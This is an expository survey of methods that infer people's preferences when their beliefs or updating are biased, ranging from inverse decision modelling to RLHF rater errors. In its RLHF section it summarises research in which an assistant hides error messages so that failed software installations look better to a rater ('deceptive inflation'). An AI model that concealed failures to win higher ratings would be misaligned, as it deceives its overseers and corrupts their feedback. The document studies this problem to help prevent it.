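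The animals in these simulations can have a wrong model of the world, but they update their beliefs using Bayes' rule or a close approximation to it. Kwon and colleagues write their equations in a general form that would allow imperfect updating, but they don't use that generality. Their version uses the same parameters for how noisy the animal's senses are and how noisy the animal thinks they are, so it excludes an animal that trusts its senses too little, which would be a natural way to produce conservatism.

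### Doctors who stop testing too soon

In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) let the investigator choose which parts of a decision-maker to hold fixed and which to infer. In their examples, they hold the values fixed and infer the biases. A simulated doctor gains 10 points for a correct diagnosis and loses 36 for a wrong one and 1 for each test. Half the patients are ill, and the tests are right 70% of the time.

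After two positive tests and no negative ones, the patient has an 84% chance of being ill. A diagnosis is then worth 2.9 on average, and ordering another test is worth 3.2. After a third positive test the chance is 93%, and the doctor should stop. Three settings change this behaviour:

- **Flexibility** is how readily the doctor departs from a default, such as a clinical guideline, to take a better action. If the default treats every action alike, flexibility is the same as choice precision in the Boltzmann model.
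- **Optimism** is how far the doctor leans towards models of the world in which things turn out well. Accurate tests are good news for a doctor, so an optimist overrates them.
- **Adaptivity** is how easily the doctor accepts surprising changes of belief. In the simulation, a doctor with low adaptivity stops testing sooner.

The formula for optimism multiplies the neutral weight on each model by exp(optimism × the value expected if that model is true). Suppose a doctor gives equal neutral weight to two models, one in which the tests are 70% accurate and one in which they are 80% accurate, and expects a value 2 points higher if the second is true. With an optimism of 0.8, the level in the simulation, the doctor puts 83% of the weight on the second model. A doctor who fully accepted the second model would put the chance of illness at 94% after two positive tests and make a diagnosis.

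Jarrett and colleagues simulated one doctor with too much optimism and another with too little adaptivity. Both tended to stop testing after two positive results. Ordinary IRL, which allows for neither bias, attributed this to the doctors' values. Both doctors considered a wrong diagnosis 3.6 times as bad as a correct one was good, but IRL estimated 2.7 for the first doctor and 2.6 for the second, so it underestimated how much they cared about mistakes.

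The researchers' method correctly distinguished the two doctors, but it started with the true payoffs. A doctor who really cared less about mistakes would also stop early. An observer who didn't know the payoffs would need the kinds of extra data or assumptions described earlier to tell this doctor from the other two.

Jarrett and colleagues also applied the method to records of 1,737 patients in a study of Alzheimer's disease. Every six months, doctors decided whether to order a brain scan. The researchers set the cost of a scan at 1 and the benefit of becoming more than 90% sure of the patient's condition at 2.5. Estimated optimism was 0.26 across all patients, but below 0.002 for women, for patients over 75 and for those with a genetic risk factor. The researchers point out that this pattern fits medical knowledge about who is at risk.

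Each of the three low estimates is negligible on its own. In the example with two models, an optimism of 0.002 would move one model's weight from 50% to 50.1%, so doctors were practically neutral about all three groups. The difference between these estimates and the overall figure is more interesting, but it depends on the assumed payoffs. If doctors valued certainty at something other than 2.5, part of that preference could appear in the estimates as optimism or pessimism.

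The updating rule has more freedom here than in the other two systems, because the doctor's reliance on each model of the world can change with the current belief and action. But the doctor still applies Bayes' rule within each model, and a doctor who is certain of the right model always updates correctly. The system therefore still cannot represent conservatism in someone who knows all the true frequencies. Jarrett and colleagues also link low adaptivity to base-rate neglect, which seems a poor match, because they describe the less adaptive doctor in the simulation as evaluating the evidence correctly and just requiring less of it.

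### Models of how people read each other

Cognitive scientists use the same calculations to study how people work out what others think and want. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) traces these Bayesian theory-of-mind models to work by Verma and Rao in 2005 and by Baker and colleagues from 2009. In these models, an observer uses Bayesian inference to work out the beliefs and desires of someone who is acting on partial information about the world.

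Such models can also describe people who reason about one another. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) gives an example in which Zoe tries to meet Ali at a bar without knowing where he works. Ali chooses each bar with probability proportional to exp(its quality − its distance from his office). If Zoe finds him at a bar, she can infer where he probably works and use this to choose a bar the next day.

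Suppose there are two equally good bars, one next to City Hall and one next to the library, and each bar is one unit from the other building. Zoe thinks Ali is equally likely to work in either building. If she meets him at the bar next to City Hall, Bayes' rule, which the paper's programs use for this step, raises her belief that he works at City Hall to 73%. With a γ of 0.5, her belief would rise to only 62%. An observer who assumed 73% and saw how far she was willing to walk the next day would then misjudge how much she wanted to see Ali.

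Language models can supply parts of these calculations that researchers would otherwise have to write by hand. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) keeps the Bayesian inference over goals and beliefs, but uses a language model to estimate how likely each action is for someone with a given goal and belief. This makes the method practical for everyday scenes, where listing every possible action and its value would be hard.

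Using a language model to estimate how likely each action is can also hide people's biases. The model learns from text about how people behave, so its probabilities may already reflect their usual mistakes in updating. Suppose it has learned that people often keep walking towards a shop after seeing that its windows are dark. It may then give this action a high probability even for someone who believes the shop is closed. The inference would then attribute that correct belief to a person whose conservatism had led them to update too little on the dark windows.

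### Letting the updating rule be wrong

| System | Starting belief | Model of the world | Updating rule | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | Can be wrong | Fixed | Bayes' rule | Inferred |
| Inverse rational control | Not estimated | Can be wrong | Bayes' rule or an approximation | Inferred |
| Jarrett and colleagues' examples | Fixed | Can be wrong | Bayes' rule within each model of the world | Fixed |

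None of the three has separate weights for the prior and the evidence. In a joint model, adding them looks easy. The observer replaces the Bayesian step with

new belief in s ∝ (old belief in s)^δ × P(o | s)^γ

and adds δ and γ to the unknowns. With two possible situations, this is the two-weight rule. The likelihood formula stays the same, and only the beliefs that go into it change. *More Than Irrational* (2025), a paper on modelling agents with biased beliefs, cites both inverse rational control and inverse decision modelling, so researchers are already working nearby.

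The first difficulty is that a prior weight below 1 is applied again at every step. With a δ of 0.5, a belief of 80% falls to 67% after one uninformative observation and to 52% after four. A researcher who divides an hour into four steps instead of one will therefore predict a different belief, even if nothing happened in that hour. One remedy is to apply δ only to the starting belief, but that is a different theory of how the person updates beliefs.

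A low δ can also resemble a belief that the world changes quickly. If the hidden situation switches with a probability of 10% per step, someone who is 80% sure of it now should be 74% sure a step later. Someone who thinks the situation is fixed but has a δ of 0.75 also drops to 74%. The two explanations differ more when people are nearly certain. Someone who starts at 95% drops to 86% if they expect switches, and to 90% if they have the low δ.

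A version of this problem arose in an experiment where a hidden state occasionally reversed. *Interacting with volatile environments stabilizes hidden-state inference and its brain signatures* reports that participants relied more on their prior beliefs when they interacted with the environment, as if they thought reversals were rarer. The researchers could rule out lower trust in the evidence, because participants were equally sensitive to it whether or not they interacted with the environment. A joint model with a free γ but a fixed rate of change might have led to the wrong diagnosis.

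Even a perfect Bayesian can look biased if the observer assumes the wrong learning rule. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) examines people who choose repeatedly between two options with unknown chances of a reward. A Bayesian who starts with no idea of an option's chance will estimate it at 67% after one reward and 75% after two. Each result moves the estimate less than the one before, because the estimate already rests on more evidence. An observer who fits a rule with a constant step size may mistake these shrinking updates for a bias that fades with experience.

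The hardest question is whether people foresee their own biases, as some of the walkers foresaw their temptation. Suppose a doctor has the payoffs and tests from Jarrett and colleagues' simulation, but a γ of 0.5. If the doctor expects to update correctly from now on, each positive test will shift their belief less than they expected, and they will need five in a row to reach a diagnosis instead of three. An observer who assumed the doctor followed Bayes' rule would conclude that the doctor was unusually afraid of mistakes.

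A doctor who knows that future tests will only weakly affect their belief sees less value in more testing. This doctor stops after three positive tests, as a Bayesian would, but believes the patient has a 78% chance of being ill, whereas the Bayesian would believe 93%. Putting the two-weight rule into the planning formula produces this second doctor, whether or not the researcher meant to assume such self-knowledge.

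To estimate γ and δ along with values, researchers would need records of what people saw as well as what they did. Both the evidence and the starting probabilities should vary, as in the ticket and card examples, and the model should let γ change with the strength of the evidence. Researchers would also need to know how people think the world changes, or study people in a setting that doesn't change.

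Even a long record of tests and diagnoses would not distinguish the doctor who foresees the bias from a Bayesian, because both would produce the same record. The researchers would have to add another kind of choice, such as a bet after the second positive test that pays 100 if the patient is ill. A risk-neutral Bayesian would pay up to 84 for this bet, while the conservative doctor would pay only up to 70.

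## Can the bias be learned instead of specified in advance?

A joint model can only detect biases that the researcher has written into it. If it leaves out base-rate neglect, for example, the effects of that bias will probably show up in the estimated preferences. The researcher can instead watch someone in tasks where their goal is known, learn from their choices how they err, and use this to infer what they want in other tasks.

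Suppose that after two good signals, the ticket buyer will pay up to 75 for a ticket that pays 100 in cash. The buyer must think the ticket has a 75% chance of winning. If they will pay up to 60 after the same signals for a ticket whose prize is wine, the wine must be worth 60 / 0.75 = 80 to them. The researcher can work this out without knowing anything about conservatism. Köszegi and Rabin move from money to fruit in a similar way, but they start with a theory of the mistake, which computer scientists have tried to do without.

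### Does the error carry over?

The method assumes that people make the same error in both kinds of task, which is doubtful even for two tasks that differ only in the strength of the evidence. The formula that Augenblick and colleagues fitted to their card experiment gives an evidence weight γ of 1.29 for people who see a 55% reliable signal. Suppose a researcher learns this number from cash tickets and applies it to a buyer who values the prize at 100 and has seen a 95% reliable signal that a ticket will lose.

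| Assumed updating | Assumed chance of winning | Value the researcher infers |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 5% | 238 |
| γ of 1.29, learned from weak signals | 2.2% | 550 |
| Fitted formula, learned from many strengths | 11.9% | 100 |

The correction learned from weak signals more than doubles the inferred value, which was already much too high. The researcher can avoid this only if the known tasks cover the conditions of the unknown ones, or if the researcher has a formula that holds beyond the known tasks.

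In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) tested how well models fitted to one group of people predict the sure amount of money another group would consider as good as a given lottery. Flexible machine-learning methods slightly outperformed standard economic models within a group in most cases, but they were less reliable across groups. The across-group error of prospect theory, an economic model of risky choice, was mostly between 1.02 and 2.62 times the best achievable error. For a random forest, which averages many decision trees, the range was 1.02 to 6.42.

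The difference nearly vanished when all the groups had seen the same lotteries. The flexible methods therefore worked for new people but less well for new lotteries, which suggests that a bias learned in one task may not transfer well to another. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) cautions that more evidence is needed on how widely this result applies.

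### Learning how people plan

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, ran an early test of the idea. They trained a neural network to imitate a person's planner, the procedure that turns a reward into behaviour. Since any reward fits any behaviour if the planner can be anything, they assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. They call this a strong assumption, because people may use different shortcuts in different tasks. They then tried two algorithms:

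- **Algorithm 1** uses some tasks with known rewards. It trains the planner on those, then keeps the planner fixed and looks for the rewards that best explain behaviour in the other tasks.
- **Algorithm 2** uses no known rewards but assumes that people are close to optimal. It first trains the planner on simulated perfect agents, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

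The researchers tested both on simulated people moving around small grids, where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Each person had one of five biases. Two kinds of people overvalued immediate rewards, and only one of these kinds foresaw the temptation. A third kind looked only a few steps ahead. The last two kinds misjudged where their moves would take them. Overconfident people overestimated the chance of the most likely result, and underconfident people underestimated it.

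Together with an unbiased person, this made six kinds of people, and the researchers also simulated a noisy version of each that followed the Boltzmann model. Each algorithm had 8,000 examples of behaviour, and Algorithm 1 had the true rewards for 7,000 of them. The score is how much reward someone would earn by planning perfectly for the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum:

| Method | Six people without noise | Six people with noise | Average |
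|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to assume optimal behaviour | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network trained to assume Boltzmann behaviour | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Algorithm 1 | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Algorithm 2 | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact planner that assumes near-optimal behaviour | 96% | 48% | 72% |

The two algorithms had the best averages, but mainly because they adapted to whether the person was noisy. Without noise, they did no better than the network that assumed optimal behaviour. Algorithm 1 was clearly better than both fixed assumptions for noisy people who overvalued immediate rewards, scoring above 98% compared with about 76% for the Boltzmann assumption.

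Of the five biases, only overconfidence and underconfidence are errors in belief. For these two, neither algorithm beat the better of the two fixed assumptions by more than about two percentage points, which is within the margin of error. So the study provides little evidence that this kind of learning helps with mistaken beliefs.

The neural network also made the planning less accurate. For an unbiased person without noise, the exact planner scored 98%, while the two algorithms scored between 86% and 89%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. This holds for people without noise, since the exact planner did better even when they were biased, but not for noisy people, for whom the exact planner usually failed.

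Algorithm 2 depended heavily on its initial training on perfect agents. Without that training, the rewards it inferred were almost worthless, scoring under 3% on average. Yet the version without the training was better at predicting behaviour. When the researchers moved the walls in the grids, it predicted 72% of an unbiased person's moves, compared with 64% for the full algorithm. Choosing between the two versions by predictive accuracy would therefore favour the one that was much worse at inferring what the person wanted.

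Shah and colleagues recommend a compromise between learning everything from data and assuming a particular bias. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, an observer who knew that someone was short-sighted but modelled the short-sightedness with the wrong formula still did better than one who assumed Boltzmann choices. Combining the two approaches has also helped researchers predict choices. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) reports that machine learning improved on the results of a 2015 prediction competition only when researchers gave it features based on psychological theory.

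### Learning what people think the controls do

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, had already tried such a compromise. They assume that people plan well but have a wrong model of how their actions affect the world. Their method looks for the model that makes a person's actions most probable in tasks with known goals, then uses that model to interpret the person's actions when the goal is unknown.

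A single known task isn't enough to learn the bias. If someone always tries to reach the same target, we could explain everything they do by assuming they think every button leads there. With several targets, this explanation fails, because the same button can't lead to all of them.

In one simulation, a person thought the arrow keys set an object's speed, when they actually set its acceleration, so the person kept overshooting the target. From attempts to reach 49 different targets, the method correctly inferred that the person was ignoring inertia. In another simulation, the person had mixed up the arrow keys. Standard IRL inferred the wrong rewards because it assumed the person knew what the keys did. It inferred accurate rewards when the researchers gave it the person's beliefs, which they had learned from known tasks. Learning the beliefs and rewards at the same time gave much worse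 results.

The researchers then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. There were nine landing sites, and each person played 45 rounds with help and 45 without. People crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. Using their method, the researchers found that the players' actions would have made more sense if the game had run more slowly.

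To help a player, the computer used this slower version of the game to work out where the player expected an action to take the craft. It then chose the action that would take the craft there in the real game. This didn't require knowing which landing site the player was aiming for. With this help, players had significantly more successful landings and significantly fewer crashes (p < 0.0001 for both). They also made 84 actions a minute instead of 18. On a seven-point scale, their average agreement that "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

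This is good evidence that the help worked, but weaker evidence that the method had found what players believed. The help also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which might have made the game easier regardless of what players believed. A comparison with help that only slowed the craft down would have tested this. Reddy and colleagues also tested the inferred rewards only in simulations, where they knew the right answer, and not with real people.

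The study offers some evidence that different people can make the same errors. The computer helped each player using a model learned from earlier players, and the researchers then checked that the player's own unassisted rounds led to the same model. But the researchers chose from a limited set of versions of the game, so players could still have differed in smaller ways.

Like the mistaken animals in inverse rational control, these players have a wrong model of the world. The method assumes that their beliefs stay fixed and doesn't estimate how they respond to evidence. The researchers consider this assumption reasonable for people who have had some practice but still find the controls difficult.

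### People who are still learning

A new subscriber to a film service may try several genres before finding out that they like thrillers best, so their choices will change even if their tastes don't. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi, Gould and Russell use two models of such a learner to study what an observer can infer from the learner's choices without seeing how much the learner enjoyed each film.

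The first is a no-regret learner, whose average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. Regret is the total reward the person would have earned by always choosing the best option, minus what they actually earned. The observer can find a good option by guessing each time that the person's last choice was the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total regret from following these guesses is at most 1 more than the person's own.

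The observer may learn nothing else. Suppose the subscriber watches a thriller every night from the start. They may love thrillers and dislike everything else, or they may like all genres equally. Either way, they have no regret and make the same choices. If the service stopped showing thrillers, the observer would not know what to suggest. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that for any method of inferring rewards, there are no-regret learners for whom the method's average error never shrinks.

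The second model is a learner who makes Boltzmann choices based on current estimates of the rewards. If R̂ₜ is the learner's estimate at time t and R\* is the true reward, the learner must satisfy

Σ (largest error in R̂ₜ for any option) ≤ f(T), summing over the first T choices

where f(T) grows more slowly than T, so that the average error vanishes. This learner keeps choosing every option now and then, which gives the observer information about all of them. If β is 1 and the subscriber has chosen thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%, the observer estimates that thrillers are worth log(60/30) = 0.69 more than comedies, and comedies log(30/10) = 1.10 more than documentaries.

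The paper proves that the observer's average error also vanishes. The bound on this error has one term for chance variation in the choices and another for the learner's errors. Both terms grow when some option is very unlikely to be chosen. The observer also has to know β.

The researchers conjecture that some method can also predict this learner's eventual choice probabilities, with a total error that grows only with the square root of the number of choices. They leave two versions of this conjecture open, one for single choices and one for choices that affect later situations. If they are true, the observer can find the best option at the same rate. The existing result already helps here, because someone whose reward estimates are all within 0.1 of the truth can lose at most 0.2 by taking the option that looks best. The conjectured bound for single choices would improve on that result because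 it doesn't get looser when an option is rarely chosen.

An observer who knows more about a no-regret learner, or can do more than watch, can get around the negative result. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) studies learners who follow a known rule for trying out options. Under the standard rules it covers, the number of times a learner tries a worse option before giving up on it depends on how much worse it is. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of tries, so the observer can infer the gap from when the learner stops. This doesn't work for a learner who tries everything at random for a fixed period and then settles on the apparent best.

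In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) let the observer pay people to choose particular options. If a thriller is worth 0.9 to the subscriber and a comedy 0.5, a payment of 0.4 for watching comedies makes them equally good. The observer keeps adjusting the payments to make the subscriber's total reward as low as possible, while the subscriber keeps looking for the best option. On average, the payments approach the amounts that make all the options equally good, which reveals the differences in value. The observer can't simply raise the payment until the subscriber switches, because the subscriber may still be responding to earlier payments. The method works for any no-regret learner.

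### Slow learners and learners who never get there

None of these results was designed for people with biased updating. But the proof for Boltzmann learners doesn't depend on how people form their estimates, as long as the errors shrink fast enough, which they do for some biased people but not others.

Suppose a donor chooses each month between a familiar charity, worth 0, and a new one, worth 1 if it is effective and −1 if it isn't. The new charity is effective, but the donor starts at 50% and never sees the results directly. Each month brings one report, which is right 75% of the time. The donor makes Boltzmann choices with β = 1. Three donors who differ only in how they update would end up as follows:

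| Donor | γ | δ | Belief in the long run | Share of donations to the new charity | Value the observer infers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 1 | 1 | Approaches 100% | 73% | 1 |
| Conservative | 0.5 | 1 | Approaches 100% | 73% | 1 |
| Neglects the prior | 1 | 0.5 | Varies between 10% and 90% | 60% | 0.4 |

The conservative donor still learns the truth, but more slowly. Each report moves their log odds half as far, so they need about 17 reports to be 99% sure, compared with about 8 for the Bayesian. Their errors add up to a finite total, so the guarantee still applies. The observer has to wait longer but doesn't need to know γ.

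The donor who neglects the prior never learns the truth. Each month, they halve the log odds they have built up before adding the new report, so old evidence fades as fast as new evidence arrives. Their belief averages about 71%, however many reports they read. An observer who assumes the donor has learned the truth will infer that the new charity is worth only 0.4 to them, and more data won't correct this.

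This donor is also not a no-regret learner, even without choice noise. With a δ of 0.5, the latest report outweighs all the earlier ones combined. A donor who always chose the charity that looked better would therefore follow the latest report and keep choosing wrongly in a quarter of all months indefinitely. If δ applied only to the starting belief, its effect would fade and this donor would learn the truth too.

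People with a wrong model of the world can also fail to learn, like the coin-watcher who became certain of a 60% chance of heads. Even people who update conservatively may never meet the condition if, like the ticket buyer, they keep facing new questions.

### Do real people's mistakes fade?

*Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) shows how to infer what bidders in online advertising auctions want by assuming that they are no-regret learners. The method estimates each bidder's value as the one that would make their regret smallest, but nobody can check this estimate against a real advertiser's true value.

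Nisan and Noti (2016), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, could check because they had assigned the values themselves. They had 120 people bid for advertising positions in groups of five, with one auction a second for 25 minutes. Each person's value was the amount they earned per click on their advertisement, which ranged from 21 to 45 coins and differed within each group. Regret fell over time, but not equally for everyone. In the second half of the session, people with the highest value lost less than 6% of what the best fixed bid would have earned them. People with the lowest value lost more than half, mostly because they bid too much.

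The errors in the inferred values followed the same pattern. In auctions where the best strategy was to bid one's true value, the typical error was about 13% for people with the highest value and 40% for those with the lowest. Methods that assume people have already found their best strategy had similar trouble.

Nisan and Noti then tried learning the bias from these known values. In the auctions with the more common payment rule, the method overestimated the lowest values by 37% on average. They therefore divided the estimate by 1.37 for anyone who usually came last, and made similar corrections for the other positions. This reduced the errors significantly, but they accept that the improvement is only an upper limit on what could be expected, because they tested the corrections on the same people they had used to calculate them.

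It is also unclear whether 1.37 measures a mistake. Nisan and Noti suggest that people with low values may have kept bidding too much because losing was frustrating. If these people enjoyed winning for its own sake, their high bids partly reflected a real preference left out by the assigned value. A researcher who learned the correction from this experiment and applied it to other bidders would then remove that preference from the estimates as if it were an error.

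## How do belief errors enter when AI systems are trained on human judgments?

Companies that build chatbots infer preferences on a large scale. They usually start by training a language model to imitate good answers, and then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the one they think is better. A second model, the reward model, learns to score answers in a way that would explain the raters' choices, and the company trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

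The scores come from the Boltzmann formula, with each answer's score in place of its expected value. If raters pick answer A over answer B 73% of the time and β is 1, A's score must be 1 higher than B's. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, the data typically contain only the question, the answers and the rater's pick, not what the rater believed about either answer.

### How a wrong belief becomes a score

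Suppose a rater compares a confident answer to a medical question with a cautious one. To this rater, the confident answer is worth 10 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the cautious answer is worth 6. The rater starts out 90% sure that the confident answer is right, then finds that it contradicts a reference page. Such a contradiction is nine times as probable if the answer is wrong, so Bayes' rule takes the odds from 9 to 1 down to even. With β = 1, two raters with the same tastes would behave like this:

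| Rater | Belief that the confident answer is right | Its expected value | Chance of picking it | Its score minus the cautious answer's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 50% | 5 | 27% | −1 |
| Conservatism (γ = 0.5) | 75% | 7.5 | 82% | +1.5 |

If the confident answer is wrong, it should score 6 less than the cautious one. The Bayesian's picks understate this gap, but they are right on average because half of the confident answers with such a contradiction are correct. The conservative rater's picks are wrong even on average, and a chatbot trained on them will learn to give the confident answer. A Bayesian who valued a correct confident answer at 15 could make the same picks, so the reward model treats the conservative rater's mistake as a preference for confident answers.

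### When raters see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study raters who can't see everything an AI system did. Let s be a full sequence of events, o what the rater sees of it, G(s) its value to the rater, and B(s | o) the probability the rater gives it after seeing o. The rater compares expected values,

E(o) = Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

and E takes the place of the scores in the Boltzmann formula. B can be any set of probabilities, so the model has room for a wrong prior, a wrong model of the world or a wrong updating rule.

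Ordinary RLHF ignores B and treats E as if it were G, so it trains the system to do what looks best to the rater. Lang and colleagues assume that the same events always look the same to the rater. They prove that if the system does what looks best and this isn't what is best, it must show at least one of two faults when compared with a system that does what is best. In deceptive inflation, it looks better by making raters overestimate its work more. In overjustification, it makes raters underestimate its work less, but the work itself is worse.

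In one example, an assistant installs software and can suppress error messages, while the rater sees only a log. Suppose a success is worth 10, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −7 and no attempt 0, and half of all attempts succeed. An empty log could mean a hidden failure or no attempt. If the rater thinks there is only a 10% chance that an empty log hides a failure, they will give it an expected value of 0.1 × −7 = −0.7.

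| What the assistant does | How good it looks on average | How good it is on average |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts the installation and shows errors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Attempts the installation and hides errors | 4.65 | 1.5 |

Hiding errors benefits the assistant unless a rater who sees an empty log assigns more than a 71% probability to a failure. If the assistant always attempts the installation and hides its errors, the log is empty only after a failure, so the correct probability is 100%. A rater who knew exactly how the system behaved and applied Bayes' rule would make no error on average.

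Too much suspicion also does harm. In another example, a successful installation displays no message by default, and a distrustful rater rewards the assistant for producing long logs, even though the rater would rather not read them.

Would it help to know B? It would, but some values can remain indistinguishable even with unlimited comparisons. Another set of values G̃ leads to the same comparisons as G if, for some constant c,

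Σ B(s | o) × [G̃(s) − G(s) − c] = 0 for every o

For example, the log of a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. If the rater thinks both possibilities are equally likely, adding 100 to the value of one and subtracting 100 from the value of the other doesn't change any of the rater's comparisons. A system trained on the wrong values might then suppress errors, even though the trainer was right about the rater's beliefs. This ambiguity doesn't arise in the example with long logs, because there the values must also be sums of rewards for the separate steps, and only one set of values meets that condition and fits the rater's comparisons.

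Lang and colleagues tried four versions of these examples with a simulated rater. Ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour, while a method that was given B found it in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because some ambiguity remained. They also prove that, when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed B causes only a small error in the inferred values. How small depends on B, and the guarantee is weak if the rater's beliefs barely distinguish between outcomes.

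### Modelling what raters believe

No rater has a probability for every possible sequence of events, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes raters' beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a robot has grasped a ball. In an early RLHF experiment, raters watching a video sometimes thought a robot hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of it. A trainer who knew the raters believed this could interpret their praise as praise for grasping the ball.

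In this model, the true value of an outcome is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the rater likes it. The rater's score uses the same weights but the features the rater believes are there. Suppose the features of an answer are correctness and polish:

| Answer | Really correct | Believed correctness | Polish | Rater's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Yes | 0.6 | 0 | 6 |
| Polished | No | 0.8 | 1 | 8 |

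A trainer who knows the rater's beliefs can work out what the rater values. The rater gave the plain answer a 6 and thought it 60% likely to be correct, so correctness is worth 6 / 0.6 = 10. The rater gave the polished answer an 8 and thought it 80% likely to be correct. Correctness accounts for all of that score (0.8 × 10 = 8), so polish is worth 0. The plain answer is in fact correct and the polished one is wrong, so they are worth 10 and 0, although the polished answer got the higher score.

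From feedback on the polished answer alone, the trainer couldn't rule out that the rater values polish at 8 and doesn't care about correctness. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the feedback determines the value of every possible outcome. They prove that a model is complete if the real features of every possible outcome can be written as a weighted sum of feature combinations that raters believe they have seen.

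The trainer doesn't know which features raters use. Lang and Forré show that a substitute model is enough if it is complete and can express every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows. These requirements are in tension because adding features makes a model more expressive but leaves more unknowns to settle. Lang and Forré suggest building the substitute from the internal features of a large neural network, which might translate into human concepts through simple weighted sums.

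All of this work is theoretical, with proofs and toy examples but no experiments. The main results assume that the trainer knows the exact score the rater would give to everything the rater might see. In practice, the hardest part would probably be modeling the raters' mistakes, because a network that represents the world accurately won't necessarily represent what a hurried rater misses.

### What do raters get wrong?

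Experiments on people who judge AI outputs suggest what a belief model would have to include. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people four hard questions each, on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Participants gave a probability for each answer before and after talking to a chatbot that they knew was usually right. The chatbot's own answer was right for three of the four questions. Half of the participants also read the chatbot's arguments for both possible answers before the conversation.

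People who hadn't read the arguments moved towards the chatbot's answer by 1.60 in log odds on average, compared with 1.07 for those who had. Someone who starts at 50% and learns only that the chatbot is right three times in four should move by log 3, or 1.10. But the conversations contained other evidence, and the people who moved further ended up with the more accurate probabilities overall, so the 1.60 isn't clear evidence of overinference.

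In a second study, 106 freelancers researched AI answers online for about 20 minutes per question. They became more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones. This fits confirmation bias, but misleading evidence online could also explain it.

Other results suggest that people are too easily persuaded. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views about Covid-19 to judge factual claims. In 448 sessions, a single AI adviser argued for a side the researchers had assigned, which was right about half the time. The published figures imply that participants switched sides in 60% of sessions when the adviser disagreed with them and 14% when it agreed, whereas a strong confirmation bias should have made them resist advisers who disagreed. When they started with the right answer and the adviser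 argued against it, they gave it up about half the time.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people anchor on their first impression of an AI. In the experiment, 2,784 people checked ten greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly read from company reports. The first three were either all right or all wrong, and this made no meaningful difference to how people judged the other seven. This is good evidence against a lasting first impression in this task. However, people may have updated their beliefs too little (conservatism), since three errors in a row are a reason to trust the AI less, or they may simply have checked each figure afresh.

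People who liked AI missed more errors in the same experiment. The researchers measured these attitudes but didn't assign them, so something else about these people could explain the difference.

There is little direct evidence. These experiments measure mistakes about facts, and none estimates how much weight raters give to evidence or tracks how a measured belief error affects a reward model. Researchers often shuffle or swap the options to cancel out order effects, which is sensible but doesn't show how large those effects are.

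### Belief or taste?

A wrong judgment on a question with a known answer can still reflect what the rater wants, even though it can't reflect a difference in taste about the answer. Beck and colleagues required half of their participants to type in the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong, and these participants marked fewer figures as wrong than the others did. Some may have noticed an error and let it pass to save effort.

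Most chatbot answers can't be checked against an answer key. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes mistakes, such as preferring a fluent wrong answer, from cases with no single correct preference, as when one user likes a detailed answer and another finds it too long. A single choice is often not enough to tell whether a person made a mistake or expressed a personal preference.

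Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, studied four widely used collections of human ratings of whether summaries are faithful to their sources. A summary is supposed to count as faithful only if the source supports every sentence. They had five language models rate each sentence, and people's verdicts on whole summaries followed the average of these ratings more closely than they followed the strict rule. A manual check confirmed that many summaries people had accepted contained real errors. Any raters who missed these errors had a false belief about the summary, but raters may instead have noticed the errors and thought them too minor to matter.

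*The human-authorship halo* (2025) reports that people who didn't know who had written two passages chose the AI-written one as the better match to a given style 55.3% of the time. Labelling the passages as human or AI-written shifted choices by 13.7 percentage points towards the one labelled human. People may have believed that a human would imitate the style better, or they may have just liked human work more.

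In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) propose that raters judge an action by what they expect the system to do next, given how capable they think it is. For example, whether a short cut along a cliff is a good choice depends on the driver's skill. To test their proposal, they randomly assigned 138 people to three equal groups. One group watched a self-driving car drive well, another watched it crash, and the third watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of videos, each with one faster drive and one more careful drive.

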